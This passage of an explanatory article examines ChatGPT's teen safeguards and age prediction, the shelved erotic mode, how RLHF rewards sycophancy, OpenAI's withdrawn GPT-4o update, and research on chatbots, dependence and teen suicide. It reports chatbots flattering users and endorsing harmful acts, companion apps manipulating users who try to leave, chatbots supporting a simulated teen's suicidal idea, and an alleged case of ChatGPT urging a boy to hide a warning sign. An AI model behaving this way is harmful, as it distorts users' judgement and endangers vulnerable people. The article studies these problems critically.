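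Some protections worked. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual role-play, and quiet hours worked unless the teenager changed the device's time zone. The clinical reviewers also thought much of the advice was sound.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

Teenagers get none of these protections if ChatGPT takes them for adults. To address this, OpenAI uses age prediction, which estimates from behaviour whether a user is under 18. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), the company announced the plan and said it would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflicted. The rollout began on 20 January 2026.

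OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a system that starts with the age a user has stated, then also considers how long the account has existed, when the person is active during the day and how they use ChatGPT over time. If the system estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT applies the teenage protections. OpenAI said it would also choose the safer version when it wasn't confident or had incomplete information.

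An adult wrongly classed as a minor can verify their age through an outside company, Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI admits on the same help page that age prediction "is not perfect".

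The Youth AI Safety Institute tested OpenAI's system for identifying underage users with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as middle-school homework, starting puberty and relying on parents for lifts. They also said they were 13, which ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version throughout. A week may be too short for a system that looks at long-term habits, and the test used too few accounts to estimate an error rate. The result is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to choose the safer version when in doubt, since a user saying she is 13 should raise doubt about whether she is an adult.

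### The erotic chatbot

Age prediction became more important in October 2025, when Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He said OpenAI was confident it could keep minors out. The lawyer Jenny Kim told the BBC that the company was "using people like guinea pigs" and asked how it would keep minors out, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI replied that it was building an age prediction system and would treat users as under 18 if it couldn't confidently confirm their age.

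OpenAI planned to launch its erotic chat feature in December, then postponed it to early 2026 and delayed it again in March. Later that month, the FT reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. Staff and investors worried that it would encourage unhealthy emotional dependence and expose minors to explicit material, according to Business Today (2026), which cites the FT. Some investors also saw a "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of intimate chats, on which there was little hard data, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026).

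OpenAI's wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed the plan in January, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the company told them it would go ahead anyway. Their objection may have contributed to the eventual decision, but it clearly wasn't enough by itself.

Age prediction was another weakness. Many reports say OpenAI's system classed 12% of minors as adults. That figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which The Decoder and Sherwood News both credit. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the rate applied "at one point", so the system may have improved since. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10%, but for users in general rather than minors.

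The Journal also reported that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. If the 12% rate held across all of them, the system would misclassify about 12 million. The real number could be lower, because teenagers who give their true age at sign-up receive the protections without any prediction. Not every misclassified teenager would look for erotica either, but even a tenth of 12 million would be 1.2 million children. According to Futurism, OpenAI told the FT that its system "performs in line with industry standards". It told the Journal that no such system could be completely foolproof. Both statements may be true even if the system is too inaccurate to keep children away from explicit material.

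OpenAI could catch more minors by requiring stronger evidence that a user is an adult, but it would then class more adults as minors. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026. If about 900 million of them are adults, wrongly classing even 5% of those adults as minors would affect 45 million people. The 5% is illustrative because OpenAI's announcement of age prediction gives no error rate for adults or minors. Misclassified adults would have to accept a restricted ChatGPT or give a selfie or identity document to Persona, and some would object.

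For an ordinary chatbot, it makes sense to accept mistaking many adults for children, because an adult can correct the mistake, while a child taken for an adult may have no reason to. An erotic chatbot would have given OpenAI a commercial reason to err towards treating users as adults, since it would lose a customer each time it wrongly turned an adult away.

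## Whether chatbots are trained to agree, and whether that causes harm

The families say OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people talking. The companies say flattery is a side effect of training and that they are trying to remove it. The training method could make a chatbot flatter users without anyone planning it, but companies still choose what to reward and what to release.

### How training rewards agreement

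A language model first learns to predict the next word in a sentence. Heikkilä traced sycophancy to a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this stage, workers called data labellers rate the model's answers as acceptable or not, and the company uses their ratings to train the model towards answers they prefer. People generally like agreeable answers, so those answers count for more in training and the model learns to give more of them.

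In a common version of RLHF, raters choose between two answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. In a toy example with invented numbers, a user shares a weak short story. One answer praises it and another points out its problems, and raters prefer the praise in 60% of such pairs. A standard reward model then scores the praise higher by the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training pushes the chatbot towards the flattering answer.

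That small gap can have a large effect. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. In the simplest version, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e raised to the power of 0.41 divided by the penalty's weight. If the chatbot initially gave each answer half the time, then with a weight of 1 it would give the flattering answer 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. A weight of 0.1 would raise that to about 98%. Real training also rewards accuracy and safety, which can counteract this effect.

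### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI upset this balance with an update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. By that Sunday it could see that the model was fawning over users. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's unusually frank account of the mistake, reports that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

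OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, had good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

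OpenAI chose to reward what users liked and let their approval outweigh its own testers' doubts, though it doesn't seem to have set out to build a chatbot that flatters users. It also acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". That acknowledgement is more useful to the families than the update itself, which can't have affected Adam Raine because he died 13 days before it came out.

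### What the companies changed

OpenAI told the FT that it was adjusting its training to steer models away from sycophancy and was building more guardrails. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Google DeepMind said it was running specialised evaluations and training its models for factual accuracy.

Training chatbots to be accurate won't prevent much of the flattery in personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot that replies "You did what's right for you", which flatters the user even though it disagrees with them.

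Anthropic uses what it calls character training. Its researchers ask its chatbot, Claude, to generate messages that involve traits such as "having a backbone" or caring about human wellbeing. A second model then writes responses that fit the traits and ranks them, so that one version of Claude in effect trains another. Anthropic's Amanda Askell said the ideal Claude would happily listen to a user's business plan, then tell them that the company's name is a sexual innuendo in the country where they want to open. Anthropic has also changed how it collects feedback from human raters.

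Character training makes the model less dependent on what raters enjoy, but the model doing the ranking may have a similar bias. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which chatbots judged possible replies to people with suicidal thoughts. The chatbots consistently overrated replies that sounded warm or validating, including ones that suicide experts considered inappropriate.

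Zuromski and colleagues report that newer models respond much better than earlier ones when a simulated teenager says outright that he wants to die, though chatbots still struggle when the warning signs are spread over several messages. It is less clear how much flattery has declined. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o among other models, but by May 2026 ChatGPT's default was GPT-5.5 Instant, so their results are a poor guide to what users get now.

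Companies may still make their chatbots more sycophantic without intending to, by making them friendlier. Three Oxford researchers retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). The warmer versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

### Whether flattery pays

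Giada Pistilli, then at the AI company Hugging Face, told the FT that companies selling subscriptions benefit from chatbots that people want to keep talking to. She added that users who feel able to share anything will also share information that advertisers can use.

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues give her argument some support. People rated flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to the model with similar questions. But they stated that intention after a single session, and nobody in the study had to pay. A subscriber on a flat fee doesn't bring in more money by sending more messages, and each reply costs the company money, but the company gains if flattery persuades the subscriber to renew.

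Flattery can also drive users away, as OpenAI found when people complained about the April update. Askell told the FT that she worried more about subtler cases, in which people take too long to realise that the advice was bad. If she is right, market pressure will remove only the flattery that users notice.

The evidence of a commercial choice is stronger for companion apps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six major ones. When users tried to say goodbye, five responded with emotionally manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, and these messages increased engagement. The summary doesn't establish that the companies intended this, but a company that tracks engagement would have a financial reason to keep such messages.

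### What flattery does to judgement

Cheng and colleagues' study, published in Science in March 2026, is the best evidence that flattery affects people who aren't already vulnerable. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did.

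They also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including deceiving others and self-harm, and reported an average endorsement rate of 47% among replies that took a clear side. The median model took a side on only 1,432 statements, so a typical model openly endorsed about a tenth of the full set. That may understate the problem, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

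The experiments had 2,405 participants in the United States, with an average age of 38. About 1,600 of them imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a supportive or a critical reply. The other 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with a flattering or a critical model. Those who chatted with the flattering model felt about 25% more in the right afterwards than those who chatted with the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, but the live chats are closer to how people use chatbots.

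Participants trusted a reply less when they believed that an AI had written it, but the reply swayed them just as much. Character.AI told the FT that every chat carries prominent disclaimers that a character isn't a real person. Given this result, those disclaimers probably won't protect users from a chatbot's flattery, though they may stop some users from mistaking the chatbot for a human.

The study compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral condition, an important gap that the researchers acknowledge. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who wasn't involved in the study, said that sycophancy tends to worsen the longer someone uses a model. The effect could build up over months,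 but the study measured intentions after only one conversation, so it can't show whether this happens.

### Dependence and loneliness

The FT also cited a study by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Heikkilä reported that a small proportion were becoming addicted, and that people who saw the chatbot as a friend also socialised less.

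Those findings are weaker than the word "randomly" suggests. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot, but participants decided how much to use it and whether to think of it as a friend. Lonely people may simply use chatbots more. The study also didn't compare flattering models with blunt ones, so it provides little evidence about sycophancy.

Chatbot use and loneliness may influence each other. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found that each predicts the other. The review also criticises the questionnaires used to measure dependence. Many are adapted from scales for smartphone or social media addiction, and some may fail to distinguish emotional dependence from reliance on a useful tool.

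*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also summarises a 21-day trial in which researchers assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This suggests that companions don't addict everyone who tries them, but a trial of this size could easily miss a severe problem that affects one user in a hundred.

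### The evidence on teenagers

Many young people say chatbots help them. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Of those who had asked in the 2025 survey, 91.7% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, though only 25% called it very helpful. Fewer than 200 respondents had sought such advice, and only 23 of them were under 15, so the survey is weak evidence about the youngest users.

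The researchers warn that the high ratings may reflect flattery more than good advice, and Cheng and colleagues' results make that plausible. A teenager who had nobody else to ask may also have been right to feel helped. Nearly two-thirds of the young people who sought advice from a chatbot had told no one about it, so the adults around them had little chance to notice bad advice.

Teenagers' own accounts are mixed, as Aria's was. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyzes Reddit posts about teenagers' relationships with companion chatbots. The posts described emotional support and a place to explore identity, but also dependence and disruption to friendships and schoolwork. People with strong feelings about their chatbots are more likely to post, so the analysis can't show how common either experience is.

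The most direct evidence on cause and effect favours the companies. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence on AI didn't predict worsening mental health. Troubled teenagers seem to have turned to AI to escape their feelings and find company.

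Nagata and colleagues caution that most other research collects data at only one point in time, so it can't show whether chatbot use or a teenager's problems came first. They think chatbots may amplify problems that a teenager already has. Matthew Nour, an Oxford psychiatrist, made a similar point to the FT, describing a "perfect storm" when a person desperate for reassurance meets a model inclined to agree. An average across all the adolescents in a study could hide serious harm to a few.

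It is doubtful that companion chatbots relieve loneliness, even for slightly older users. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a randomised study of 296 first-year university students. Every day for two weeks, some texted another student, some talked to a chatbot set up to act as an encouraging friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. But a teenager may not have another student to text at 2 a.m., and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* suggests, based on earlier research on students, that companions may be "a lifeline for students in acute distress".

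### Whether a chatbot caused a particular death

Researchers have good evidence that the chatbots they tested flattered people, and that flattery can change someone's judgement in the short term. The evidence that flattery causes lasting dependence is much weaker. Neither finding would establish that a chatbot caused a suicide.

Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the support service Crisis Text Line, found no research that had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affect their risk of suicide. In most studies, researchers instead write single messages and send them to chatbots. In one, researchers posed as a teenage girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. The message resembles what Sewell Setzer wrote about joining his character. The test shows that chatbots can miss an obvious danger, but not how a real girl would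 have reacted to their replies.

Chat logs from real teenagers record only what happened. To know whether a chatbot caused a boy's death, we would also need to know what he would have done if it had answered differently or if he had never used it. Messages that grow darker over time could reflect either a worsening illness or a harmful chatbot. Similarly, OpenAI's count of the times ChatGPT told Adam to seek help doesn't show what effect those messages had. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during crises, none of whom reported contacting a crisis line after the chatbot suggested it.

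Better studies of large groups would help, but they couldn't settle an individual case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that heavy chatbot use doubled the suicide rate from 5 to 10 in every 100,000 teenagers. About half of the deaths among heavy users would have happened anyway, and the statistics couldn't identify which ones. A finding of no effect could also be misleading, because the total wouldn't change if chatbots caused five deaths and prevented five others.

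In a civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than scientific certainty. California juries usually decide whether the defendant's conduct or product was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a trivial contributor but not necessarily the only cause. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore wouldn't by themselves defeat his parents' case. But a factor generally doesn't count as substantial if the same harm would have happened without it, so the jury would still have to judge what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. OpenAI could also argue that suicide is an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, and the family could reply that it was foreseeable.

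Jurors can draw on evidence outside the chat logs, such as medical records, testimony from friends and relatives, and psychiatrists' opinions. It would be very hard to prove that ChatGPT made Adam suicidal, but jurors may find it easier to judge his parents' allegation that ChatGPT urged him to hide the sign he wanted his family to find. If the transcripts support that allegation, a jury could decide that he was already suicidal but that ChatGPT still deprived his family of a chance to save him.
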